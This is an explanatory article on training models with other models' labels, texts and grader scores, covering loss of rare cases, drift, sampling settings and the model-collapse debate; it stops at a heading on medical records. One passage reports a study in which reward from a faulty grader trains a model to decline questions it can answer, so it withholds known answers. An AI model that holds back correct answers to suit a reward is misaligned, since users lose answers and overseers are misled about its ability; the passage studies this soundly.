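# Training on model-generated labels and scores: loss of rare cases and transfer of grader errors

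## What it means to train on another model's labels or scores

In the classic machine learning setup, a model learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show or recordings paired with transcripts. Developers now give much of this work to other models, which may write the examples, label existing ones, or score the answers that the model in training produces.

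The *teacher* is the model that produces the texts or labels used for training, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. A *grader* is anything that scores or accepts outputs during training. It may be a language model acting as judge, a reward model (a model used only to score outputs), or a program that compares an answer with an answer key.

The student can learn only from examples that the teacher wrote and the grader accepted. This seldom matters for common inputs, because there are many examples and the teacher usually gets them right. But the whole dataset may contain only a few dozen examples of an uncommon input, so a few dozen mistakes on that input can leave the student with no good examples of it.

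### Four arrangements

Developers rely on a model most fully when it writes whole texts for the next model to train on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists synthetic data from three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also used specialised models to add data for domains, languages and tasks where it is scarce. The training text totals more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the summary does not give the synthetic share.

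Such texts vary in how much of the real world they retain. At one extreme, *It's All Training* (2026) presents a corpus of entirely synthetic text, generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, for pretraining, the long phase in which a language model learns from raw text. Other developers have a model rewrite real documents. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that rephrases a document or changes its format, and rewards the rewriting model for staying faithful to the source. The motive is again a shortage of data, because computing power has grown faster than the supply of human text worth training on. The facts in a rewritten document come from a person, but a model chooses the wording and what to keep.

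In other projects the inputs stay real and only the answers come from a model. Such an answer is called a *pseudo-label*, and training treats it as true. Speech recognition relies heavily on pseudo-labels because people have transcribed little of the vast amount of recorded speech on the internet. *Granary* (2025), a dataset in 25 European languages, offers 643,000 hours of pseudo-labelled speech. NVIDIA trained its speech model Canary-1B-v2 largely on Granary. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) reports that people labelled 227,000 of the model's 1.7 million hours of training data, or 13%. Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser, had helped to make the pseudo-labels, and its transcripts can contain words that nobody spoke. To avoid passing this error on to the new model, the team added 36,000 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts.

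Online platforms can also train on a model's labels for their users' messages. The reason, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), is that labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and new slang and coded insults appear faster than moderators can work through them.

A grader can also filter training data. A teacher produces candidate examples, and the student trains only on those the grader keeps. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains a model to carry out statistical tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 worked analyses. The developers kept the 3,851 (83.5%) that had a usable form and reached the known right decision. An analysis with faulty reasoning can still pass such a check if it reaches the right decision.

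Where no answer key exists, another language model usually filters the training examples. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used this method to train a model to decide which permissions to grant a subordinate agent. A judge model passed 2,871 of 4,413 generated example runs. On a sample of 100, a second judge reached the same overall decision 91% of the time, which suggests that the choice between the two judges matters little. This agreement doesn't establish whether the 1,542 rejected runs should have been discarded, since two models can make the same mistake.

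Finally, the grader's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student makes several attempts at a task, and the grader scores each one. Training then adjusts the student to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring attempts less likely.

The task may be real here, but the student writes the answer and the grader alone scores it. If the grader is a program that runs test cases, its scores are mostly accurate. Many tasks have no test cases, and for these *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes having the model in training grade its own answers using a rubric. The model's developers say this takes only a small set of human annotations, whereas the older method needed a great many to train a separate scoring model. Because the student and grader are the same network, they are also likely to share mistakes.

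Developers sometimes combine these arrangements. To build DeepSeek-V4, they first trained specialist models in various domains, then had a single student model learn from more than ten of them at once. The student generated the text and was trained to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token.

### The terms on one example

Suppose a firm that makes electric heaters has 10,000 messages from customers, of which 100 (1%) report a dangerous fault. The firm wants a small, cheap model that labels each message "urgent" or "routine". Dangerous faults are a *rare case*, a kind of input or output that makes up a small share of the real data. All the rare cases together, such as dangerous faults, letters from lawyers and messages in Maltese, form the *tail*.

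The firm has a large model, the teacher, label the messages, then trains the small model, the student, on those labels. Suppose the teacher labels 40 of the 100 dangerous messages "routine" and gets everything else right, for an accuracy of 99.6%. These mistakes are noise if they are scattered randomly among the 100. But if they are exactly the messages in which a customer describes the fault calmly, mentioning a slight smell or a plug that has gone brown, the teacher has a *blind spot*, a kind of case it systematically gets wrong. A teacher that labels every message about a fireplace "urgent" has a blind spot in the other direction. Graders can have both kinds of blind spot too.

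Now suppose the student answers all 10,000 messages, getting 9,500 right and 500 wrong, and a grader marks the answers. A wrong answer that the grader accepts is a *false accept*, and a right answer that it rejects is a *false reject*. If the grader accepts 100 of the 500 wrong answers, its false-accept rate is 20%. If it rejects 190 of the 9,500 right answers, its false-reject rate is 2%. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls these the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate.

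A grader with an overall false-reject rate of 2% can still reject most of the correct answers about dangerous faults. Suppose the student is right on 90 of the 100 messages about dangerous faults, and 81 of the grader's 190 false rejects fall on those 90 answers. The false-reject rate is then 90% on dangerous faults and 1.2% on everything else.

The firm can compute such numbers only if it has *held-out truth*, correct answers that are used only for measurement and never shown to the grader or the student. It needs these most when the grader is a *reference-free judge*, a language model that grades an answer without seeing the correct one, because the firm then can't detect a false accept from the grader's scores alone.

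Next year the firm may let the student label the new messages and train a successor on those labels. A *generation* is one full round in which a model produces data and the next model trains on it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how, over several generations, common patterns can take up a growing share of the data while rare ones fade, so that each generation starts with slightly fewer rare patterns than the one before. This kind of degradation is called *model collapse*, although studies define the term differently and the loss of rare patterns is only one of the definitions.

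### Four ways to lose a rare case

When a student model fails to flag a customer's report of a burning smell, any of four things may have gone wrong in training. The resulting failures look much alike from the outside, and researchers know much more about some of the causes than about others.

A rare case may be missing from the training data altogether. Suppose the firm cannot use its customers' messages for privacy reasons and has a teacher write 10,000 invented ones. A teacher that reproduces the real shares perfectly will write about 100 messages on dangerous faults. But a particular fault that turns up in one message out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, since 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37. This can happen even if the teacher has no bias against that fault. Random change in shares that comes only from finite samples is called *drift*. The way a model generates text can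 add a bias. Xie and Hu point out that a low temperature, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely words more often, prunes uncommon outputs. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because an answer that the student never produces cannot earn a reward.

The mathematics of this loss is solid, and researchers have observed it over repeated generations. They disagree about how much of the loss remains when the training data still includes real data. The disagreement matters because some developers do combine real and synthetic data. The pipeline in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for instance, always mixes synthetic text with the original data, specifically to avoid collapse.

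A rare case can also be present in the data but carry the wrong label, as the 40 calmly worded messages do. This is arguably worse than absence, since the student learns from 40 examples that such a message is routine. Kath and colleagues report a similar problem in real abuse detection. Language models such as Flan-T5, which their developers had tuned to follow instructions, labelled too few messages as abusive. Models with further training on human feedback, including GPT-3.5, labelled too many. The direction of the error held across datasets and prompts, so the error was systematic rather than noise. These models are now old, so the finding is better evidence that labelling models can err in a consistent direction than of how any current model errs. Wrong labels are also harder to identify where abuse is implicit, because human annotators agree with one another only moderately.

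A grader can also reject right answers. The grader in the example rejects 81 of the student's 90 right answers on dangerous faults. If the firm uses the grader as a filter, only nine of those answers remain for the next training run. If the firm uses its score as a reward, the student learns to answer "urgent" less often. *Selection* is a directed change in shares that arises because a grader accepts or rewards some outputs more often than others. A larger sample reduces drift but not selection, because the grader will reject the same kind of answer at the same rate however many it grades. The evidence here comes mostly from controlled experiments, in which researchers have the correct answers and can count the false rejections. A firm that relies on a grader because it has no answer key cannot count them.

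In the remaining case, the student can still identify the right answer but doesn't give it. This requires a way to decline, so we also allow the reply "not sure". *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used a simple reward scheme for such a setup: 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and 0.5 for declining. At the heater firm, the grader accepts only one in ten right answers about dangerous faults, so a right answer earns 0.1 on average, while "not sure" always earns 0.5. Training will therefore push the student towards "not sure" on these messages, however well it can recognise them.

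Here, a model "knows" an answer if it gives the right one when it can no longer decline. Yue and Vance tested this with factual questions of one kind that their trained model had come to refuse. With the option to decline removed, it answered 94% of them correctly. This evidence is direct, but it comes from a single study, mainly of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) answering questions that need only a few words. It is not yet known whether models withhold answers in the same way when they write at length. The distinction would matter to the firm because more examples of dangerous faults would help a student that had seen very few, but a student that withholds the answer needs a grader that rewards giving it.

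## How repeated sampling drops rare outputs

Rare outputs can disappear even if every model exactly reproduces the share of each kind of message in its training data. Suppose the heater firm deletes its customers' messages after a year, and from then on trains each new model on n messages, all written by the previous model. Assume for now that each model reproduces the shares exactly and writes every message as an independent random draw from them.

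Let n be 1,000. About ten in 1,000 real messages report a dangerous fault, and about one in 1,000 mentions a plug that has gone brown.

### Drift

If a kind of message has share p, the probability that all n draws miss it is (1 − p)^n. For brown plugs this is about 37%, the same as for the one-in-10,000 fault earlier, because the expected number of copies is again one. If the draws miss them, the next model learns from 1,000 messages with no brown plugs and gives them a share of zero, so neither it nor any of its successors will ever write one. A kind that makes up 5% of the messages has practically no chance of being missed.

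Yet the expected share of brown plugs never falls. If the firm ran the whole loop many times, the average share across runs would stay at 0.1%. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves this and gives the variance after one generation of full replacement as p(1 − p)/n. For brown plugs, the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the share itself. For a kind that makes up half of all messages, it is 1.6 points, which hardly matters. Luck can also double the share of brown plugs, and a later generation can reverse that, but it cannot bring brown plugs back once their share reaches zero.

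Geneticists have studied this process since the 1930s. In the Wright-Fisher model, a population of fixed size is completely replaced in each generation, and each new member copies its gene variant from a random member of the previous generation. Riis shows that a model which learns only word frequencies follows exactly this process when it is retrained on its own output, with rare words in place of rare gene variants. Yoon, Hu and colleagues draw the same parallel in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024).

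The process always ends with only one kind left. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that a kind with share q eventually vanishes with probability 1 − q. The brown plugs therefore have a 99.9% chance of vanishing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only thing the model writes about. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that the same thing happens for a much wider class of outputs if no outside data enters the loop.

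That ending usually takes many generations to reach. A common measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly picked messages are of different kinds, which equals one minus the sum of the squared shares. Its expected value shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/n in each generation, because two random picks from the new set, allowing repeats, are the same message with probability 1/n and are otherwise independent draws from the old shares. With n = 1,000, expected diversity falls by only 1% over ten generations and takes almost 700 to halve, but brown plugs disappear much sooner than that.

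### How long a rare kind lasts

To follow the brown plugs beyond the first generation, treat each message about one as the founder of a family line. The model writes as many messages as it learned from, so each message leaves one copy on average in the next set. It may also leave none, or several. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, a very good approximation here, then a line dies out within k + 1 generations exactly when the lines of all its copies die out within k. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies gives a simple recursion:

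new loss = exp(−(1 − old loss))

Starting from a loss probability of 0, this gives exp(−1) = 0.37 after one round, exp(−0.63) = 0.53 after two, and so on. The lines descended from different copies die out almost independently, so for a kind with ten expected copies, such as the dangerous faults as a whole, the probability of losing all of them is the probability for one expected copy raised to the tenth power.

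| Generation | Brown plugs gone (1 expected copy) | All dangerous faults gone (10 expected copies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

In the 16% of runs where brown plugs survive ten generations, they have grown to about six messages in 1,000 on average. This growth offsets the losses in the other runs, so the expected share stays constant even though most runs end at zero.

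*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives a general formula for the chance that a kind of output survives repeated sampling. A kind with np expected copies in a sample of size n survives k generations with probability 1 − exp(−np·g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_{k+1} = 1 − exp(−g_k). The formula is exact if the sample size follows a Poisson distribution. For a fixed n, it gives a lower bound that closely matches the paper's simulations. The paper also proves that g_k always lies between 1/k and 3/k, so the time a kind lasts grows roughly in proportion to its number of copies. A kind with 100 expected copies has a 50% chance of disappearing within about 285 generations.

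Words that occur once or twice make up a large part of the vocabulary of any natural text, and many of them disappear in the first few generations. Suresh and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting takes a long time in these simple models is true of words with hundreds of copies. An earlier result by Seddik and colleagues covered only total collapse, which would take on the order of a million generations in the test that Suresh and colleagues ran, with a million words or word pieces per generation. Suresh and colleagues' formula predicts how many distinct words or word pieces remain at each generation. It matched their experiments on Wikipedia text, even for models that take the preceding words into account, which the proof does not cover.

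Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested drift more directly. He trained trigram models, which choose each word from the two before it, on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's output. After 12 generations, the training text contained 20% of its original rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent). Le's prediction, which used only the word counts and random draws, with nothing fitted to the result, was also 20%. For *Moby-Dick*, both figures were 18%. The prediction was within three percentage points in every generation for both books, including in runs that mixed in fresh text, so drift accounts for practically all of the loss in a model this simple.

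### Losses from the way a model generates text

The calculation so far assumes that a model draws from the probabilities it has learned, but developers often alter those probabilities first. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. The temperature setting raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales them all to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature makes uncommon outputs even less likely.

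Suppose the model can continue a message with either "works well", at a probability of 99%, or "smells odd", at 1%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises each probability to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and then rescales them to sum to 1. The 1% becomes 0.01^1.25, about 0.0032, and the 99% becomes about 0.988, so after rescaling the rarer option has about 0.3%. The next model, trained on these outputs, learns this lower share. If the firm uses the same temperature again, the share falls to about 0.08%, and after a third round to about 0.013%.

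A larger sample would prevent drift, but it does not prevent this loss. Out of a million messages that reach this point, 10,000 would originally continue with "smells odd". About 3,200 do after one round, 760 after two, and 130 after three. The decline is also more predictable than drift, because the expected share falls every round. How fast it falls depends on the probabilities of the other continuations. If the model had 100 possible continuations with 1% each, a lower temperature would not change their probabilities, so the rare continuations most at risk are those with a much more likely alternative.

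As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, temperature leaves every token with some positive probability, so developers almost always combine it with a cut-off. In *top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, the model ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a threshold, typically between 90% and 95%. In the example, "works well" reaches the threshold alone, so "smells odd" disappears in the first round, however many messages the firm generates. It can survive only in contexts where the model gives it a higher probability.

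Temperature and top-p can also act together. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example where the possible next words include "fox", "dog", "cube" and the Chinese word for fox. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts probability to the English words, so the Chinese word drops out of the top-p set. This helps in that case because a model writing in English should not switch to Chinese.

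Developers have good reason to cut off the improbable tail of a model's predictions, because it contains nonsense as well as rare truths and the model's probabilities don't separate the two. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which proposed top-p sampling, found that text generated without any cut-off was the hardest of its samples to understand. In one example, the model produced the made-up word "umidauda", apparently as the name of a bird species. The cut usually improves a single message for the person reading it. It becomes a problem when developers train another model on thousands of such messages, because the cut also removes rare truths from the training data.

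Experiments confirm that these settings matter, although their effects don't follow the order the example might suggest. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared six ways of generating text in a loop without real data. The models deteriorated most under the two deterministic methods, greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and beam search, which looks for the most likely whole passage. Among the random methods, which included top-p sampling at 95%, a temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text, and diversity fell by about 70% for both models by the last generation. One possible reason is that temperature distorts the relative odds of all options in every round, while top-p sampling preserves them among the options it keeps.

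Image generators have a comparable setting, the guidance scale. Raising it makes images follow the text prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for six rounds and varied a dozen factors, including the amount of data and the learning rate. The guidance scale had the greatest influence on how fast the pictures deteriorated. The best values were about 2.5 for drawings and 1.5 for photographs. At 7.5, a common choice, colours became saturated and patterns repeated, while at 1.0, the lowest setting, the pictures blurred until they had no structure left. More variety therefore doesn't always protect an image model, perhaps because it also lets more of the model's own errors into the next training set.

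### Errors in the fit

The third source of loss is the model's failure to reproduce its training data. According to Shumailov and colleagues, this can happen because the model is too simple to represent the data or because the training procedure doesn't find the best version of the model. Their example of the first cause is a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps. Even with unlimited data, the curve puts a lot of probability in the gap between the humps, where there may be hardly any real cases. If this were the only error, it would occur just once, because the next bell curve can copy the first perfectly. In practice, it combines with the other errors.

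Le's drift prediction can reveal errors in the fit, since any departure from it must have another cause. He trained a small character-by-character neural network on Darwin's book, and after six generations its training text contained only 4% of the original rare words. Most of the loss came at the first copy, because the network could not spell rare words reliably and misspelled most of them, not because it failed to sample them.

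The results were different for OPT-125m, a pretrained language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Le restarted every generation from its original pretrained weights. At the first copy it kept 75% of the rare words, slightly fewer than the 78% that drift alone predicts, but by the tenth generation it had kept 59%, against a prediction of 33%. Le's likely explanation is that the pretrained weights still retain information about words that have vanished from the training text, so the model puts some of them back. An output that disappears from the training data is therefore lost permanently only if the model has no other source of knowledge about it. Developers who start from a pretrained model have such a source, at least for anything that was in its original training data.

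### The 2024 experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues had used the same small model in their *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and split the text into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens. The next generation trained on these continuations, which formed a training set of the same size. They ran each experiment five times.

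They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text started at 115, and fine-tuning on real data lowered it to a mean of 34. For later generations trained only on generated text, the paper reports a loss in performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points, but the first reading is hard to reconcile with the earlier mean of 34. Performance fell only slightly in a second version of the experiment, which kept a random 10% of the original data.

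Later models also produced more and more texts to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected when the tail shrinks. At the same time, a new tail grew, made up of texts that the first model would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The later models therefore lost real rare cases and gained false ones, so a simple count of unusual outputs could miss the loss. Penalising repetition made the models worse, roughly doubling the perplexity.

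The experiment doesn't isolate drift, because the models wrote their continuations with beam search, which narrows the output more than most methods do. The paper's theory section instead assumes that models sample from their learned probabilities and that each trains only on data from the one before. Le's later experiment removes much of this doubt, because it used ordinary sampling at temperature 1 with no human text as prompts, and perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations. Beam search may have strengthened the original result, but the deterioration also occurs without it.

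### What a missing tail costs the next model

Once a teacher has lost its tail, generating more data from it helps only up to a point. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, calculate where that point lies. They assume that the i-th most common kind of case has a share proportional to i^−β, with β greater than 1, a pattern that fits word frequencies and many other natural data. The teacher produces only the k most common kinds. The student is as simple as possible: it answers correctly on every kind that appears in its T training examples and fails on all others. Its error on real cases then follows, up to constant factors,

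error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The first term covers kinds that have not yet appeared in the student's training examples. T examples include kinds down to a rank of about T^(1/β), so this term shrinks as T grows. The second term is the real share of all kinds beyond rank k, which does not depend on T. Once T exceeds about k^β, more examples bring almost no improvement.

If β = 1.5 and the teacher produces only the 1,000 most common kinds of case, the error begins to level off at around 32,000 examples. The rarer kinds make up about 2.4% of real cases, and the student will fail on them however many of the teacher's examples it trains on.

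The same floor appears even if nobody cuts the tail on purpose, because a finite sample misses the rarest kinds. A teacher's T₀ real training examples include kinds only down to a rank of about T₀^(1/β), which is about 10,000 for a million examples and β = 1.5. Dohmatob and colleagues extend this to n generations by adding the same loss each time, so the floor rises in proportion to n. That estimate is better read as an upper bound. The recursion for drift gives a slower rise, because the kinds most at risk mostly disappear in the first few rounds. With β = 1.5 and samples of equal size, the missing share after ten rounds is only about 1.8 times what it is after one.

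Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes rare outputs rarer but doesn't remove them, so a student trained on the samples learns more slowly, but its error can keep falling. A temperature of τ changes the tail exponent from β to about β/τ, so a temperature of 0.8 raises an exponent of 1.5 to 1.875. (Dohmatob and colleagues write that temperatures above 1 narrow the tail, but by their formula, temperatures below 1 do.) In this example, a student would need 1,000 times as many examples to cut its error to a tenth if it learned from real data, and about 5,600 times as many if it learned from the sampled data.

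Dohmatob and colleagues tested these predictions on two neural networks. They fine-tuned one of them, the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, on Wikipedia text that earlier versions of the model had generated at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p threshold of 90%. Additional data helped less in each generation, and the second generation's data was much less useful than the first's. These results agree with the theory, but the experiment combines the effects of temperature, top-p, sampling error and fitting error, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

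In their other test, they trained networks to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large answers are rare in this task, since the answer k appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A network trained on real examples learned new divisors in sudden bursts as its training data grew. A network trained only on another network's answers stopped improving early and never learned some of the divisors that the first had learned.

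## What changes when real data is kept

If a firm deletes its customers' messages, its models can permanently stop mentioning brown plugs. Most developers keep their old data, so suppose the heater firm does too, and each of its models still writes 1,000 new messages. The outcome then depends on which messages the firm uses to train the next model.

Researchers compare three regimes. In the *replace* regime, each model trains only on the newest batch, as it did when the firm deleted everything else. In the *accumulate* regime, it trains on the original messages and on every batch written since. In the *accumulate-subsample* regime, the firm also keeps everything, but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size, because the firm has only so much computing power. After ten rounds, the three regimes look like this:

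| Regime | Messages on file | Messages the next model trains on | Real messages among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accumulate | 11,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Accumulate-subsample | 11,000 | 1,000 | about 91 |

### Why a rare kind stays in the pool

The firm's files can be modelled as an urn with 1,000 balls, one of them brown. In each round, the firm draws 1,000 balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and then adds 1,000 new balls in the colours it drew. This is a version of the Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The original brown ball never leaves the urn, so brown plugs cannot disappear from the files.

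The share of brown balls can still change by chance. In round k the urn holds 1,000k balls, so 1,000 draws pick a lone brown ball 1/k times on average and miss it with a probability of about exp(−1/k). The probability of missing it in all ten rounds is therefore about exp(−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)), or about 5%. In those runs, the urn ends up with one brown ball among 11,000. Other runs end with more, and the expected share stays at 0.1% throughout.

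The share also settles down over time, because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the urn. The batch from round k has a weight of 1/(k + 1) when the firm adds it. With a starting share of p and batches of size n, the variance of the share therefore approaches about

(p(1 − p)/n) × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.64 × p(1 − p)/n

For brown plugs, this is a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, no matter how many rounds the firm runs. A single round of full replacement already gives 0.1 points.

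If only one of 11,000 records on file mentions brown plugs, a random subset of 1,000 will leave it out ten times out of eleven. A model trained on such a subset may never write about brown plugs, but a later subset can still include the original record.

Keeping the original data protects only the kinds of message it contains. The old files won't help with a fault in a new heater that no customer had reported before the firm switched to generated messages. The urn calculation also assumes that models reproduce shares faithfully. If a low sampling temperature instead halves the share of brown plugs in every batch, and each batch replaces the last, their expected share falls to about a thousandth of its starting value in ten rounds. If the data accumulates, it falls to about a third in ten rounds and a ninth in 100. Keeping the originals slows the loss a great deal, but the share still approaches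 zero as generated messages accumulate.

### Experiments with the three regimes

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the regimes in five settings. They fitted a bell curve, smoothed scattered points into a density, ran linear regression, fine-tuned language models, and pretrained small language models on children's stories. They measured the *test loss*, the average error on real examples not used in training. For a language model, this is the logarithm of perplexity.

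When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the test loss rose in every setting, usually with no sign of levelling off. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed stable. When models trained on fixed-size subsets of the accumulated data, the loss rose more slowly than when data was replaced and usually levelled off, but at a higher value than when models trained on all of it. Accumulated synthetic data sometimes lowered the loss, as in the smoothing task, where generated points filled gaps between the real ones.

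For the bell curve, they prove where accumulation ends up. With n draws per round, the expected variance of the fitted curve settles at a fixed fraction of the true variance:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

This is 84% for n = 10 and 98% for n = 100. When new data replaces the old, the variance shrinks to zero for any n, so the curve eventually loses its tails.

The fine-tuning test used Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and about 12,500 examples of instructions and replies. The loss on real text rose when each model trained only on its predecessor's output. It did not rise when the generated examples accumulated alongside the original ones, even though only a tenth of the training data was real by the tenth round.

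It is less clear whether developers should train on all their synthetic data. Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many different mixtures, and found that both the number of real examples and their share of the data affected the loss. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a similar number of synthetic ones helped. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always hurt, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture containing ten times as many real examples. The threshold comes from one model and one dataset, so it may not apply elsewhere. But the result suggests that a developer with plenty of real data may gain more by removing synthetic examples than by collecting more real ones. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a simple statistical model of language, in which real data keeps the model close to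 the original distribution only if developers choose the amount of synthetic data carefully.

Text on the web may not fit any of the three regimes, because models can also rewrite what is already there. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) built a loop in which the newest model regenerated the entire dataset at every stage, and the researchers then added a fixed amount of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages, and they could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six. Rare kinds of text can disappear from the regenerated part, but the new human text can bring them back.

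They also propose a remedy based on the fact that a model tends to assign very high probabilities to text it wrote itself. Their training method ignores every token that the model already predicts with a probability above some threshold, such as 90%, so the less predictable tokens, including the rare ones, have more influence on training. By their measure, models could then be trained on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they deteriorated.

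### The dispute over collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they use the term for different things. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Some concern the average loss, which may rise a little, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others concern changes in the shape of the distribution, where its variance shrinks, distinct groups merge, the tail disappears or invented cases appear. Another is that additional data improves the model less than it should.

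Whether a model counts as having collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but another group concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many prominent studies delete all earlier data after each round. Companies that train large models instead keep adding real and synthetic data to what they have, improve its quality and use more computing power each time. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers can readily avoid several of the catastrophic outcomes under these conditions, but they consider the threat to the tail of the distribution real. Several of these researchers also worked on *Collapse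 or Thrive?*, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.

The strongest opposing result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They show that a synthetic share as small as one in 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Their theory concerns regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d input features. One rule produces the real labels and a slightly different rule produces the synthetic ones. Let c² measure the mismatch between these rules, σ² the noise in the labels, n the number of training examples and s the synthetic share. When n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

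σ²d/n + s²c²

More data shrinks σ²d/n but leaves s²c² unchanged, so the error levels off at s²c². At a synthetic share of one in 1,000, this floor is a millionth of c². If σ² and c² are equal, the floor exceeds σ²d/n only when the firm has more than a million examples per feature. At a share of 10%, it does so with more than 100 examples per feature.

This result assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows and that the mismatch never shrinks. A developer can lower the floor by improving the teacher or limiting the amount of synthetic data. The paper reports that experiments with language models and image networks support the theory, but the formula does not cover language models that learn from free text.

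The papers on the two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that in linear regression, the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates, but grows with every round if new data replaces the old. Even when the error stays below a limit, it may still stop falling at a level that more data can't reduce. The limit should reassure developers who fear that their models will become useless, but those who pay for ever larger datasets have reason to worry that the extra data won't reduce the error.

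### When the average hides the tail

Both results concern average error, so neither shows what happens to rare cases. Suppose dangerous faults make up 1% of real messages, but an otherwise perfect model has come to assign them a probability of 0.1%. Its loss on a real message about such a fault rises by ln 10, or 2.3. But only one message in 100 is about a dangerous fault, and the model now gives all the others a slightly higher probability, so the average loss per message rises by only 0.014. The total loss on a 50-token message may be around 100, so the firm would not notice the increase.

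The average loss can therefore stay stable while most of the tail disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish *population risk*, the expected loss over all real data, from *tail risk*, the expected loss on improbable data alone. The stable test losses in *Collapse or Thrive?* are good evidence about population risk but provide little evidence about tail risk, except in the bell-curve test, where the variance directly shows how wide the distribution remains.

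### Large-scale pretraining on mixtures

The largest experiments with mixed data cover only one generation, but they come closer to how companies train language models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with synthetic text, which was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbook chapters that it had written around keywords from the web.

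At the larger data sizes, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Rephrased text alone had no such advantage. Textbook-style text alone did notably worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. A high synthetic share also worked less well for larger models than for smaller ones.

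These results fit the idea that real text contains something synthetic text lacks, and that a rewritten document keeps more of it than an invented one. Kang and colleagues see no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but the textbook mixtures show the pattern that theories of collapse predict.

Their main measure was again an average, taken over a range of English texts. They also found that individual words raised the loss when they were common in the test texts but rare or missing in the training data. Plain web text covered more of the vocabulary than the synthetic sets, but it did not give the best average result. A developer who chooses a mixture by average loss may therefore choose one that covers fewer rare words.

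### A test on medical records

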